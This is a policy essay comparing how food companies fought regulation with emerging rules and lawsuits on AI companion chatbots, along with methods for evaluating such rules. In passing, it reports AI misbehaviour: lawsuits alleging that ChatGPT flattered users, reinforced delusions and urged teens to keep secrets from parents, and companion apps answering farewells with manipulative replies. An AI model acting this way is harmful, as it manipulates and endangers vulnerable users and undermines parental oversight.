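### How food companies fought rules

Phillip Baker and colleagues (2025), in the last of three papers on ultra-processed food in *The Lancet*, argue that the industry's political power is the main obstacle to regulating it. They describe companies lobbying politicians, paying for research, suing governments and working through trade groups. Baker and colleagues want much stricter rules, so this is one side's account, but journalists and courts have documented many of the episodes.

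In 2015 *The New York Times* reported that Coca-Cola had given $1.5 million to help start the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who argued that Americans worried too much about what they ate and too little about exercise. The group closed within months. Because exercise is good for people, the group's research could be accurate and still help Coca-Cola by drawing attention away from soft drinks. Funding may also affect what researchers conclude. Maira Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues (2013) examined reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Reviewers without food industry ties found that the drinks could be a risk in 10 of 12 conclusions, while reviewers with such ties called the evidence insufficient in 5 of 6.

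In California, soft drink companies used a ballot measure to bargain with the legislature. By 2018 four cities had taxed sugary drinks and others were considering it. The companies paid to collect signatures for a measure that would have required a two-thirds vote for any local tax increase, including taxes for police and libraries. Alarmed legislators offered a trade. They banned new local taxes on soft drinks and other groceries until 2031, and the companies withdrew their measure the same day. This pre-emption has since weakened. In 2023 a state appeals court struck down the penalty for cities that disobeyed, and the following year voters in Santa Cruz approved a new tax.

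Companies can also win in court without showing that a rule is a bad idea. In 2012 New York City's Board of Health barred restaurants, cinemas and stadiums from selling sugary drinks in cups larger than 16 ounces (about half a litre). The soft drink industry's trade association and other business groups sued. A judge blocked the rule the day before it was due to take effect, and in 2014 the state's highest court held that the appointed board had exceeded its authority by making a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. The court didn't decide whether smaller cups would reduce obesity.

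An agency that sets limits for chatbots could lose in court in the same way. New York's new law on AI companions for minors explicitly lets the attorney general add to the list of banned features, so those additions should be easier to defend than the cup limit was.

In Chile, PepsiCo and Kellogg's went to court over the ban on cartoon characters, arguing that it violated their rights to trademarks such as Tony the Tiger. Companies also argued that the black octagonal labels broke international trade rules. Tim Dorlach and Paul Mertenskötter (2020) attribute the labels' survival partly to officials who knew enough trade law to answer that argument. A small country without such officials might have dropped the labels, even if it would have won the case.

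### Why Denmark repealed its fat tax

In October 2011 Denmark began taxing saturated fat at 16 kroner per kilogram in foods containing more than 2.3 grams of it per 100 grams. The tax added about 2 kroner to a 250-gram pack of butter before sales tax. Just over a year later, parliament agreed to repeal it from January 2013, and the government also dropped its plan for a sugar tax.

The Danish government said that its tax on saturated fat had raised prices and companies' administrative costs, put jobs at risk and encouraged Danes to shop in Germany. Food manufacturers and farmers had campaigned against the tax throughout. It was also easy to oppose because it covered meat, cheese and butter as well as snacks. A dairy can't take the saturated fat out of butter as easily as a soft drink maker can replace sugar, so most producers had to pay the tax.

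The tax seemed to change what people bought. Jørgen Dejgård Jensen and Sinne Smed (2013) found that purchases of butter, margarine and oils fell by 10% to 15% in the first months, though some shoppers had stocked up beforehand. Smed and colleagues (2016) estimated that the tax had cut saturated fat intake by 4%, while another team found only a marginal effect. The 4% estimate appeared three years after the repeal, so when politicians repealed the tax they had complaints about prices but almost no evidence about health.

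### Cost, choice and poorer households

Food companies usually argue that a rule will eliminate jobs, restrict choice and hurt the poor. Researchers who checked the warnings about jobs have found little support for them. Guillermo Paraje and colleagues (2021) found no effect on employment or wages in Chile's food industry after the labelling law, and Hannah Lawman and colleagues (2019) found no rise in unemployment claims in the year after Philadelphia taxed soft drinks. Changing a recipe still costs money, and shoppers pay part of it, as the model of the Chilean cereal market showed.

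The argument about choice is stronger than many campaigners admit. When AG Barr cut the sugar in Irn-Bru, customers signed petitions and hoarded the old version, much as users protested over the loss of GPT-4o. The company later brought out a high-sugar version based on a 1901 recipe, which it could not have done if high-sugar drinks had been banned instead of subject to a levy.

Whether a rule hurts the poor depends on how companies respond. A tax that mainly raises prices takes a larger share of a poor household's income, even if that household also gains more in health. Britain's levy largely avoided this problem because most companies changed their recipes. A levy on assistants would hurt poor users if companies responded by dropping their free tiers.

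AI companies also argue that differing state laws are complex to follow. A developer serving the whole country may have to follow dozens of definitions of "companion chatbot", which is harder for a start-up than for OpenAI. The developer could apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, but then legislators in, say, New York would be deciding how chatbots talk to people in Texas.

### Campaign money and a ballot measure for chatbots

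In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for the most advanced AI models and was running for Congress. Bores later sponsored the Assembly version of New York's law on AI companions. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own political groups for state elections.

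The AI industry is less united than the soft drink industry was. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. Anthropic isn't neutral, since a company that already runs expensive safety tests might gain from a law that makes its rivals run them too. But when one developer claims that a rule is impossible to follow, legislators can ask another whether that's true.

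California's voters nearly faced two competing measures on chatbots. After Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots in October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot initiative, and OpenAI proposed a milder one. In January 2026 the two agreed on a joint version that included independent audits, and OpenAI promised at least $10 million for the campaign. Adam's Law, which the governor signed that September, also requires audits.

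OpenAI used a similar tactic to the soft drink companies, but with a different result. The soft drink companies gave up their measure in return for a ban on local action. OpenAI ended up supporting new duties for itself, though it gained a say in how others wrote them.

Researchers who study assistants also depend on the companies that make them. OpenAI was a partner in the best-known month-long trial of ChatGPT, and outsiders would have struggled to do some of that research without the company. The trial reported that heavier users were lonelier, a finding unfavorable to OpenAI. But a company can influence a field without changing any results if it funds studies of users' vulnerability and leaves studies of its own training signals to others. Public funding and a legal right of access to data would reduce that risk.

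### Pre-emption from Washington

Food businesses sometimes support national rules. After New York City and other places required calorie counts on menus, the main restaurant trade association supported a federal law, which Congress passed in 2010. That law covers chains with at least 20 outlets and stops states from imposing different calorie-labelling rules on them. Chains didn't have to comply with it until 2018.

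Congress first considered pre-empting state AI laws without setting a national rule in their place. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters tried again that autumn, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in November to oppose the idea.

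On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome, and federal agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws. He also asked White House advisers to draft a bill that would pre-empt state laws.

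The order can't cancel a state law by itself, because a president needs an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. The task force can sue, but it has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Under the order, the draft bill should leave states free to protect children. This made a law about AI companions for minors a less likely target than one about assistants that flatter adults, although the exception covered only the draft bill and not the task force's lawsuits.

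States kept passing chatbot laws. Levy reported in October 2026 that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI, though governors acknowledged that it had more power to do so than they did. Members of Congress have proposed both pre-emption and rules, such as the Senate bill to keep minors off AI companions.

A federal law could set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If Congress required a break reminder every three hours as a floor, Washington State could keep its hourly reminder for minors, but it would have to drop that reminder if the rule were a ceiling. A ceiling is easier to defend when the evidence is good enough to choose one rule for everybody. Little is known about which chatbot rules work, and a ceiling would prevent states from trying different ones.

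### When a government can require a notice

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies therefore have more freedom to object to a required warning in the United States than in Chile. But in 1985, in a case about a lawyer's advertisements (*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*), the Supreme Court allowed states to require some notices. The information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, without being unjustified or unduly burdensome.

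In 2019, after the drinks industry sued, a federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco rule that required advertisements for sugary drinks to warn that such drinks contribute to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. The court objected to the warning's size. It had to fill 20% of the advertisement, but the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half as big would work. Most of the judges therefore didn't need to decide whether the wording was accurate and uncontroversial. A regulator who tests several versions of a notice before choosing one will be more likely to choose one that works and better prepared to defend it in court.

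Recent lawsuits over social media are a useful guide to how judges may treat chatbot warnings. In November 2026 NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York over a law requiring mental health warnings on social media platforms. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, reports the group's view that the state is forcing websites to act as its "mouthpieces". Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that the group is also challenging California's warning.

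A notice that "you are talking to an AI" should be much easier to defend, because it is short and nobody disputes it. A warning that "this chatbot may harm your mental health" would be much harder to defend, because the month-long trials found little or no average harm to adults. A label giving the share of test disputes in which an assistant wrongly sided with the user would fall between the two. The number would be factual, but a company could argue that the choice of test was controversial, citing the disagreement among sycophancy benchmarks.

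### Words or product design?

A law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that no less restrictive rule would work. In 2011 the Supreme Court used this test to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The court objected that the state's studies showed only a correlation between the games and aggression, and that the effects were small. New York could face the same objection if a company challenged its ban on flattering minors, since the best experiments on flattery tested adults.

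Courts usually apply an easier test to rules that govern how a product works, regardless of what it says. The state must show that the rule serves an important aim and doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to. A rule that requires a working exit button or limits night-time notifications has a good chance of passing. The table shows how a court might treat some of the rules proposed for assistants, though judges could disagree about any of them.

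| Rule | Likely treatment | Hardest thing for the state to show |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that the user is talking to an AI | Factual disclosure | That repeating it is useful |
| A mental health warning | Disputed message | That the warning is accurate |
| End the session when the user presses "exit" | Product design | Very little |
| No unprompted messages at night | Mostly product design | That a default setting wouldn't be enough |
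| No flattery | Limit on content | That flattery causes serious harm |

The line between design and content is not always clear. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) describes a challenge to an Arkansas law against algorithms or design features that could cause a user to attempt suicide, buy drugs, develop an eating disorder or become addicted to social media. Arkansas says the law regulates design, but if a feature does harm only because of the posts it shows, a platform has to judge the posts to comply. The line is even harder to draw for a chatbot, because its "design" is largely a tendency to produce some words instead of others.

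Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies count as protected speech. In May 2025, in a family's lawsuit against Character.AI, federal judge Anne Conway declined to hold that they did at that early stage. She also let the family's product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The parties settled before an appeals court could review either point. Users may still have a right to receive a chatbot's replies even if the model has no speech rights of its own.

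Judges have become somewhat more willing to accept limits that protect children. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors' use of social media, according to Masnick and Gellis, who write for Techdirt and strongly oppose such laws. Neither case concerned what a chatbot may say, so a sensible legislator would write each part of a chatbot law to survive even if a court strikes down another.

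### Lawsuits over meals and conversations

A lawsuit needs no new statute, so it can be the quickest way to respond to a new harm, but the claim can be hard to prove. In 2002 a group of New York teenagers sued McDonald's, claiming that its food had made them obese and its advertising had misled them. In 2010 the judge refused to let them represent a larger class because each person's weight depended on their own diet, exercise and family history, and the plaintiffs soon dropped the case. By then about half of the states had passed laws shielding food companies from obesity claims.

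More recent plaintiffs have had similar trouble. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed a case by Bryce Martinez, who had developed diabetes and fatty liver disease at 16 and blamed ultra-processed food. The complaint named many companies and brands but didn't say clearly enough which products Martinez had eaten, how often, or how they had caused the illnesses.

In December 2025, San Francisco sued ten large makers of ultra-processed food. The city accused them of unfair and deceptive business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal claim for harm to a whole community. The nuisance claim lets the city use evidence about the population instead of proving that a particular product harmed a particular resident. It still has to show that the companies behaved unlawfully and that their conduct contributed to the harm.

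Families who sue over a chatbot have a large advantage over the teenagers who sued McDonald's because they often have the whole conversation, so a jury can read what the chatbot said in the hours before a death. The transcript doesn't settle causation, since the person may have been in crisis long before opening the app, and the company can point to replies that told them to seek help. But a jury can examine specific replies far more easily than ten years of fast-food meals.

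Lawsuits are better suited to rare disasters than to slow, widespread harm. Someone who spends two hours a day with an AI companion and sees less of their friends has little to show a court, and few lawyers would take the case.

Even for disasters, lawsuits may deter too little. Suppose a feature that keeps people talking contributes to ten deaths or serious injuries a year, which a court would value at $5 million each. If one family in five sues and wins, the company expects to pay $10 million a year for $50 million of harm. It will remove the feature only if doing so costs less than $10 million. If the company has just $4 million left, it can't pay more than that, whatever a jury awards. (The numbers are invented.)

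### What happened to Character.AI

Former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. Judge Conway's ruling came in this case. Other families later sued too. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reports three new complaints in two days in September 2025.

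The next month, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to the lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. The threat of liability seems to have changed the product before regulation did.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The same week, Kentucky sued Character.AI in what Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first chatbot harm case by a state. The state's attorney general argued in the complaint that the company's new policy was not a complete ban and that it still lacked effective age checks.

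Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It is tempting to conclude that lawsuits and regulation killed it, and its chief executive did blame "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But the company had a more basic problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration:

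| | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 (average) | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 (average) | 2.5 |
| Highest monthly revenue from all sources | 5.3 |
| Loss as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.ai said legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. If revenue had matched its best month, the company still would not have covered its computing costs in 2026, before paying any employees or lawyers.

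Losing teenage users may have cut Character.ai's revenue, but it would also have cut its computing costs. Demand for companions hadn't collapsed. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts companion apps' mobile revenue at $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure three years earlier. The company had already tried advertising, in-app purchases and cheaper models.

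Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Character.AI planned to sell its platform in bankruptcy with data from more than 21 million American accounts, including users' chats and the risk scores it had given some of them. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, and the company asked the court to keep its financial backer secret. The proposed $10 million deal didn't require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections.

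Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in late November. They argued that state law barred the sale of minors' chats, and that a buyer would have to provide the safeguards that companion chatbot laws require. At the December 1 auction, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part of the bid for the platform was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

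The announcement also says that no accounts or data belonging to under-18s will go to the buyer. The attorneys general had asked for at least that, so their objection probably helped. But a teenager who signed up with a false birth date may still count as an adult. As of December 5, the court had not approved either sale but had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

Character.AI is asking the bankruptcy court to let it sell its assets free of earlier claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyer could run the same chatbots without paying for most of the harm they allegedly did before the sale, and people with unpaid claims would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. There may not be much to share, because the company filed with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M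 Sale Bid From Disney*. Legislators who rely on liability could require companies that run companion chatbots to carry insurance, as many governments require of drivers.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, a much richer defendant, in their own courts. According to the Platformer newsletter's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Arizona also claims that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026).

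Like San Francisco, the states rely mainly on consumer protection law. They will argue that OpenAI told the public its product was safe when it wasn't, which may be easier to prove than a claim that a chatbot caused a particular death. New Mexico used this approach against Meta and won $375 million in penalties, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. Meta then settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion and agreed to new safety measures for children.

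OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers. Platformer expects it to argue also that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech and that the people harmed were already in crisis. The free-speech argument is weaker against a claim about OpenAI's own advertising than against a court order restricting what ChatGPT may say, because the First Amendment doesn't protect a company that misleads its customers.

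OpenAI also says it wants policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". This position serves its interests as a defendant. It is also partly right, because a settlement binds only the company that signs it, and a rival could attract users who dislike the safer version. Soon after Meta settled, it urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

Lawsuits can also lead to rules that no legislature has debated. The eight states want a court to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That demand has little to do with flattery or dependence, and a state judge is poorly placed to decide whether it is a good idea.

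The cases may also make companies less open about their mistakes. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and according to PPC Land, its complaint cites OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become too agreeable. Lawyers might now advise other companies not to publish such admissions. Legislators could respond by requiring developers to report these failures and limiting how plaintiffs can use the reports in court.

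## Testing whether a rule worked

A rule can survive lobbying and lawsuits and still do little for the people it should protect. To find out whether it helped, a regulator has to estimate what would have happened without it, which usually means collecting data well before the rule takes effect. Food researchers have done this for years, and one of their best-known results turned out to be wrong.

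### From the product to the person

A food or chatbot rule works in four steps. A company changes its product, people come across the changed version, they consume less of whatever was harming them, and their health or wellbeing improves. Any step can fail even if the previous one succeeded.

Most evaluations of food policies measure only the early steps in this chain. *Inequalities in Research on Food Environment Policies* (Blanchard, Ray and colleagues, 2024) found 388 publications on whether food policies were effective. About two-thirds measured the food environment, such as recipes, labels or advertisements, 35% measured behaviour, such as purchases or diets, and only 9% measured health. A third of all the publications reviewed collected data just once, after the policy began, so they couldn't show a change.

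Britain's soft drinks levy is unusual because researchers studied its effects all the way through to people's health. Pell, Mytton and colleagues (2023), in *Statement*, list studies of sugar in drinks, household purchases, children's obesity and hospital admissions to remove decayed teeth. Those admissions fell after the levy. More often, researchers have to model the health effect. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies* predicts that warning labels would cut adult obesity in England by 4.4 percentage points, but the uncertainty range is 0.1 to 10.8.

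Effects usually shrink along the chain because people switch to something else and health has many other causes. In Chile, total calories fell by much less than calories from "high-in" products. *Changes in Children’s Adherence to Sustainable Healthy Diets* reports that childhood obesity there fell from 24.6% in 2016 to 23.3% in 2023, but those two figures alone don't show what the labelling law contributed.

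The same shrinkage could make a successful chatbot rule look useless. Suppose a law stops companion apps from manipulating users who say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found that the five apps using this tactic answered 37% of farewells with a manipulative reply, and that the most effective reply kept people about 82 seconds longer. Someone who says goodbye twice a week would save about a minute a week (2 × 0.37 × 82 seconds). If they use the app for an hour a day, their use would fall by only about 0.2%, even though the company had dropped the tactic entirely. A survey about loneliness would not detect so small a change, but the rule might still be worthwhile, since the replies may also bring people back the next day.

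### Projecting what would have happened

The basic equation for an interrupted time series, as Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) give it in a corrigendum to their own tutorial, is

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the outcome in a given week, such as the sugar an average household buys. T counts the weeks since the data began, and T₀ is the week the rule started. X is 0 before the rule and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the weekly trend before the rule. β₂ is the jump or drop when the rule starts, and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend from then on.

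Something else may have changed in the same week, so researchers often add a comparison group that the rule didn't affect. This is a controlled interrupted time series. In a version simplified from *Impact of legislative reform on coercive measure use*, a study of child psychiatry, the equation becomes

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X + β₄G + β₅GT + β₆GX + β₇G(T − T₀)X

G is 1 for the group under the rule and 0 for the comparison group, so β₀ to β₃ now describe the comparison group. β₄ is the difference between the groups' starting levels, and β₅ is the difference between their earlier trends. β₆ is the extra jump in the group under the rule, and β₇ is the extra change in its trend. The estimated effect of the rule in week T is therefore β₆ + β₇(T − T₀).

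For example, suppose the earlier trend predicts that users in states with a chatbot rule will spend 60 minutes a day on companion apps, and they spend 55. A simple time series would put the effect of the rule at a fall of 5 minutes. But if use in other states is 2 minutes above its own trend, perhaps because the apps have added better voices, the controlled estimate is a fall of 7 minutes.

To test the British levy, Rogers and colleagues compared purchases of soft drinks with purchases of shampoo, hair conditioner and liquid soap. A drinks levy shouldn't affect how much shampoo people buy, and shampoo sales don't vary much with the seasons. If households in the study stopped scanning some of their shopping, recorded purchases of both shampoo and cola would fall, and the comparison would correct for the missing data.

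Comparing drinks with toiletries can't correct for events that affect only drinks. Purchases of bottled water were 15.7% below trend, and Rogers and colleagues couldn't think how the levy could have caused this. They suspect *Blue Planet II*, a BBC nature series that made viewers worry about plastic waste. If a television programme can change water purchases that much, other events could have changed cola purchases.

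The method assumes that, without the rule, both groups would have departed from their earlier trends by the same amount. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) tested several versions of the method on simulated data with a known true effect. It found that researchers often can't detect when the groups' trends break the method's assumptions. The most reliable version was to subtract one group's figures from the other's in each period, then analyse the difference while allowing its trend to curve. A regulator could specify this version in advance, though it can't correct for a badly chosen comparison group.

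### The levy estimate that shrank

In March 2021 the *BMJ* published the first estimate of the levy's effect on household purchases a year after it began, a fall of about 10% in sugar from soft drinks. While extending the work to a second year, the researchers found that they had made a mistake.

Researchers use weights to make a sample resemble the whole population, for example by counting a household more heavily if the sample has too few like it. Kantar, the market research company that ran the shopping panel, had supplied weights for this. *Correction* (Rogers, Pell and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team had added a second, weekly weight to allow for changes in the number of British households. They had inverted it by mistake, so weeks that should have counted for more counted for less. The second weight was also unnecessary, because Kantar's weights already adjusted for these changes.

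| Change per household per week, March 2019 | Retracted paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar from top-tier drinks | −18.0 g | −16.2 g |
| Sugar from lower-tier drinks | −12.5 g | −11.5 g |
| Sugar from untaxed drinks | +15.3 g | +19.2 g |
| Sugar from all soft drinks | −29.5 g (−9.8%) | −8.0 g (−2.7%) |
| Volume of all soft drinks | No clear change | +189 ml (+2.6%) |

The correction changed the figures for each group of drinks only a little, but it cut the reported total reduction by nearly three-quarters. A careful reader might have noticed the problem in the original paper, where the three groups add up to a reduction of 15.2 grams, so about half of the reported 29.5 grams had to come from milk, juice and other drinks that the levy didn't cover. In the corrected paper, they add up to 8.5 grams, close to the total of 8.0.

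The retracted paper's margin of error ran from 3.1 to 55.8 grams, so the 10% was always less certain than it sounded. The corrected figure lies within that range, but partly by luck, because a margin of error accounts for chance and not for mistakes in preparing the data.

The researchers posted a warning in May 2022, but the *BMJ* didn't retract the paper until December 2023. Retraction Watch's *BMJ retracts article about effect of UK sugar tax* (2023) notes that other scientific papers had cited it 84 times, and that British government and World Health Organization documents had used it too. Jean Adams, one of the researchers, said the journal's extra rounds of peer review caused most of the delay. Meanwhile, the team wrote to researchers who had cited the paper and told government officials about the error.

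The same weight had distorted an earlier paper on the two years between the levy's announcement and its start. That paper had found no clear change in sugar from soft drinks, while the corrected version found a rise of 1.7%. The journal's editors and statistical reviewer approved the new analysis without seeing the data, because Kantar owns it. The team has published its code, but rerunning it requires buying the data. If outsiders could have checked the work easily, they might have found the error before the researchers did.

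### How much history to use

In Chile, Taillie and colleagues found weaker results when they projected the trend from only 18 months of purchases before the law instead of 36. With 30 or 24 months, the fall in calories from food was about the same as with 36, but the fall in calories from drinks got smaller with each shorter period.

Small errors in a trend grow as researchers extend it. The middle of the law's second phase came about 30 months after the law began. If the projected trend was off by one calorie per person per day each month, the projection would be off by about 30 calories by then, nearly as much as the estimated net fall of 36.

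A longer baseline isn't always better, because older data may be worse. Taillie and colleagues had no supermarket nutrition data from before 2015, so they relied partly on later packets for 2013 and 2014. The households in the panel also became better educated over the study, and better-educated people may have been changing their diets anyway. The researchers concluded that they couldn't say for certain which baseline to prefer. They published all four results, which is more honest than choosing one.

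Mass protests and the pandemic kept Taillie and colleagues from studying the law's third phase. They expect its results would have been similar, since the stricter limits covered only about 2% more products, but nobody can check. In Britain, Rogers and colleagues ended their obesity study four months early to avoid the pandemic and any stockpiling before Brexit. A regulator who plans to wait five years for a definitive answer may never get one, so it makes sense to collect useful results from the first few months.

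### Designing an evaluation of a chatbot rule

Suppose a state requires companion apps to switch off unprompted messages to minors by default. Before the rule begins, the evaluators should publish one main outcome for each step:

| Step | Main outcome | Where the data comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Unprompted messages per week to new accounts registered to minors | Test accounts |
| Exposure | Share of minors' accounts that still receive them | Company records |
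| Use | Minutes per night on any chatbot after 11 pm | Volunteers' phones |
| Wellbeing | Hours of sleep, and difficulty cutting down | Surveys |

Evaluators should name the outcomes they will measure in advance, because with dozens to choose from, some will improve by chance, and a company or campaigner can pick those afterwards. They should also say what kind of change they expect, since looking for the wrong pattern could hide a real effect. Messages the rule bans should stop almost at once, for example, while sleep might improve gradually. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, call specifying the expected change essential but say researchers often omit it.

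The evaluation plan should include checks for possible harms. The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) reports that Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius are concerned about reminders that a chatbot isn't human. People may confide in a chatbot because they think a machine won't judge them, so reminding them could deepen their attachment. An evaluation of these reminders should therefore check for a rise in attachment as well as a fall.

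Researchers should start collecting baseline data before legislators pass the rule, because companies may change their products early, as British drinks makers did. Researchers have hardly any time left to start a new survey before the state laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, so they will have to rely on records that companies already hold. The first duties under Adam's Law in California begin in July 2027, so researchers still have about seven months to survey teenagers there.

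American states offer better comparisons than Chile or Britain had. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, counts 16 states that had passed some kind of chatbot law by the end of July 2026, so most states had not. The laws also start on different dates. If late-night use falls in Washington in January and in California in July, soon after each state's rule begins, a single national event can't easily explain both declines.

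For rules that protect only minors, adults in the same state can serve as a second comparison. People aged 18 and 19 are the obvious choice, because they resemble 17-year-olds more than older adults do. The child psychiatry study similarly compared patients in Stockholm's services for children with young adults in the same region. Suppose late-night use falls by 10 minutes among minors and 4 among adults in the state with the rule, and by 3 and 2 minutes in other states. Minors' use fell by 6 minutes more than adults' in the first state and by 1 minute more in the others, so the estimated effect of the rule is 5 minutes.

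The evaluators also need to know whether people have moved to apps that the rule doesn't cover. Each company has data only on its own users, so some volunteers would have to share their phones' records of time spent on every app. A small sample may not settle the question. Rogers and colleagues checked whether British households replaced sugary drinks with sweets and found no clear increase. But their margin of error ran from 16 fewer grams of sugar a week to 52 more, and the saving from drinks was only 8 grams. Sugar from sweets could have risen by several times that saving without the study detecting it.

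### False ages, national changes and new models

A rule for minors can appear to work because children lie about their age. Suppose ten teenagers use an app under their real ages, eight for 30 minutes a day and two for two hours. Their average is 48 minutes. If a new time limit leads the two heavy users to register again as adults, the average among recorded minors drops to 30 minutes, although nobody has cut down. They would also raise the average among recorded adults, which makes the rule look even better when minors are compared with adults. Researchers can avoid this by getting ages from parents or schools and following the same people throughout, whatever age the company has on record.

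Companies can create the opposite problem by improving their product everywhere. A developer that doesn't want to maintain fifty versions of its assistant may apply one state's rule to the whole country. If use then falls by 10 minutes in that state and by 9 elsewhere, a comparison between states shows an effect of only 1 minute and misses most of the rule's benefit. Test accounts in several states would show that the product had changed in all of them. Evaluators could then compare the results with other countries, or with apps that didn't change.

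Model updates can make a rule look more or less effective than it was. If a developer releases a less flattering model in the week a state's rule begins, evaluators can't separate the two effects using that state's figures alone. Comparing that state with others helps if they all get the new model at the same time, but not if the company releases it in some places first. Companies should therefore give evaluators a dated list of changes to models, standing instructions and notifications. Testers can also run the same scripted conversations with the assistant every week to find changes that a company forgot to list.

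Randomization would deal with most of these problems. A law could let a company apply a new default to a random half of its users first and to everyone else three months later. Both halves would get the same model updates and live through the same news. Legislators might reasonably refuse to delay a rule against encouraging self-harm, but delaying a rule on bland notifications by three months would do little damage.

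### How many people a trial needs

To plan a trial of a rule that makes assistants less warm, researchers could start with the one-in-23 result from Kirk and colleagues and assume that, without the rule, 25% of users would come to want the assistant more while liking it less. If the rule spares one person in 23, or 4.3 in 100, the share falls to 20.7%. The number of people needed in each arm of the trial is roughly

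n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.25 and p₂ is 0.207. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless rule would appear to have an effect one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the trial would detect a real effect of this size four times in five. The trial would need about 1,460 people per arm. If 11% drop out, as in the month-long trial, researchers would need to recruit about 1,640 per arm.

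A real rule would probably have a smaller effect than the trial did. If it made assistants cooler by only a third as much and reached three users in ten, the difference between the arms would fall to about a tenth, from 4.3 percentage points to 0.43. Because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, a trial would then need about 155,000 people per arm, roughly a hundred times as many.

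A university is unlikely to survey 310,000 people about their feelings towards a chatbot, but a company with a billion weekly users could. Even if only one person in twenty answered, it would need to invite just 6.2 million of them. Such a small effect would still matter at that scale, because 0.43 percentage points of 50 million users is about 220,000 people.

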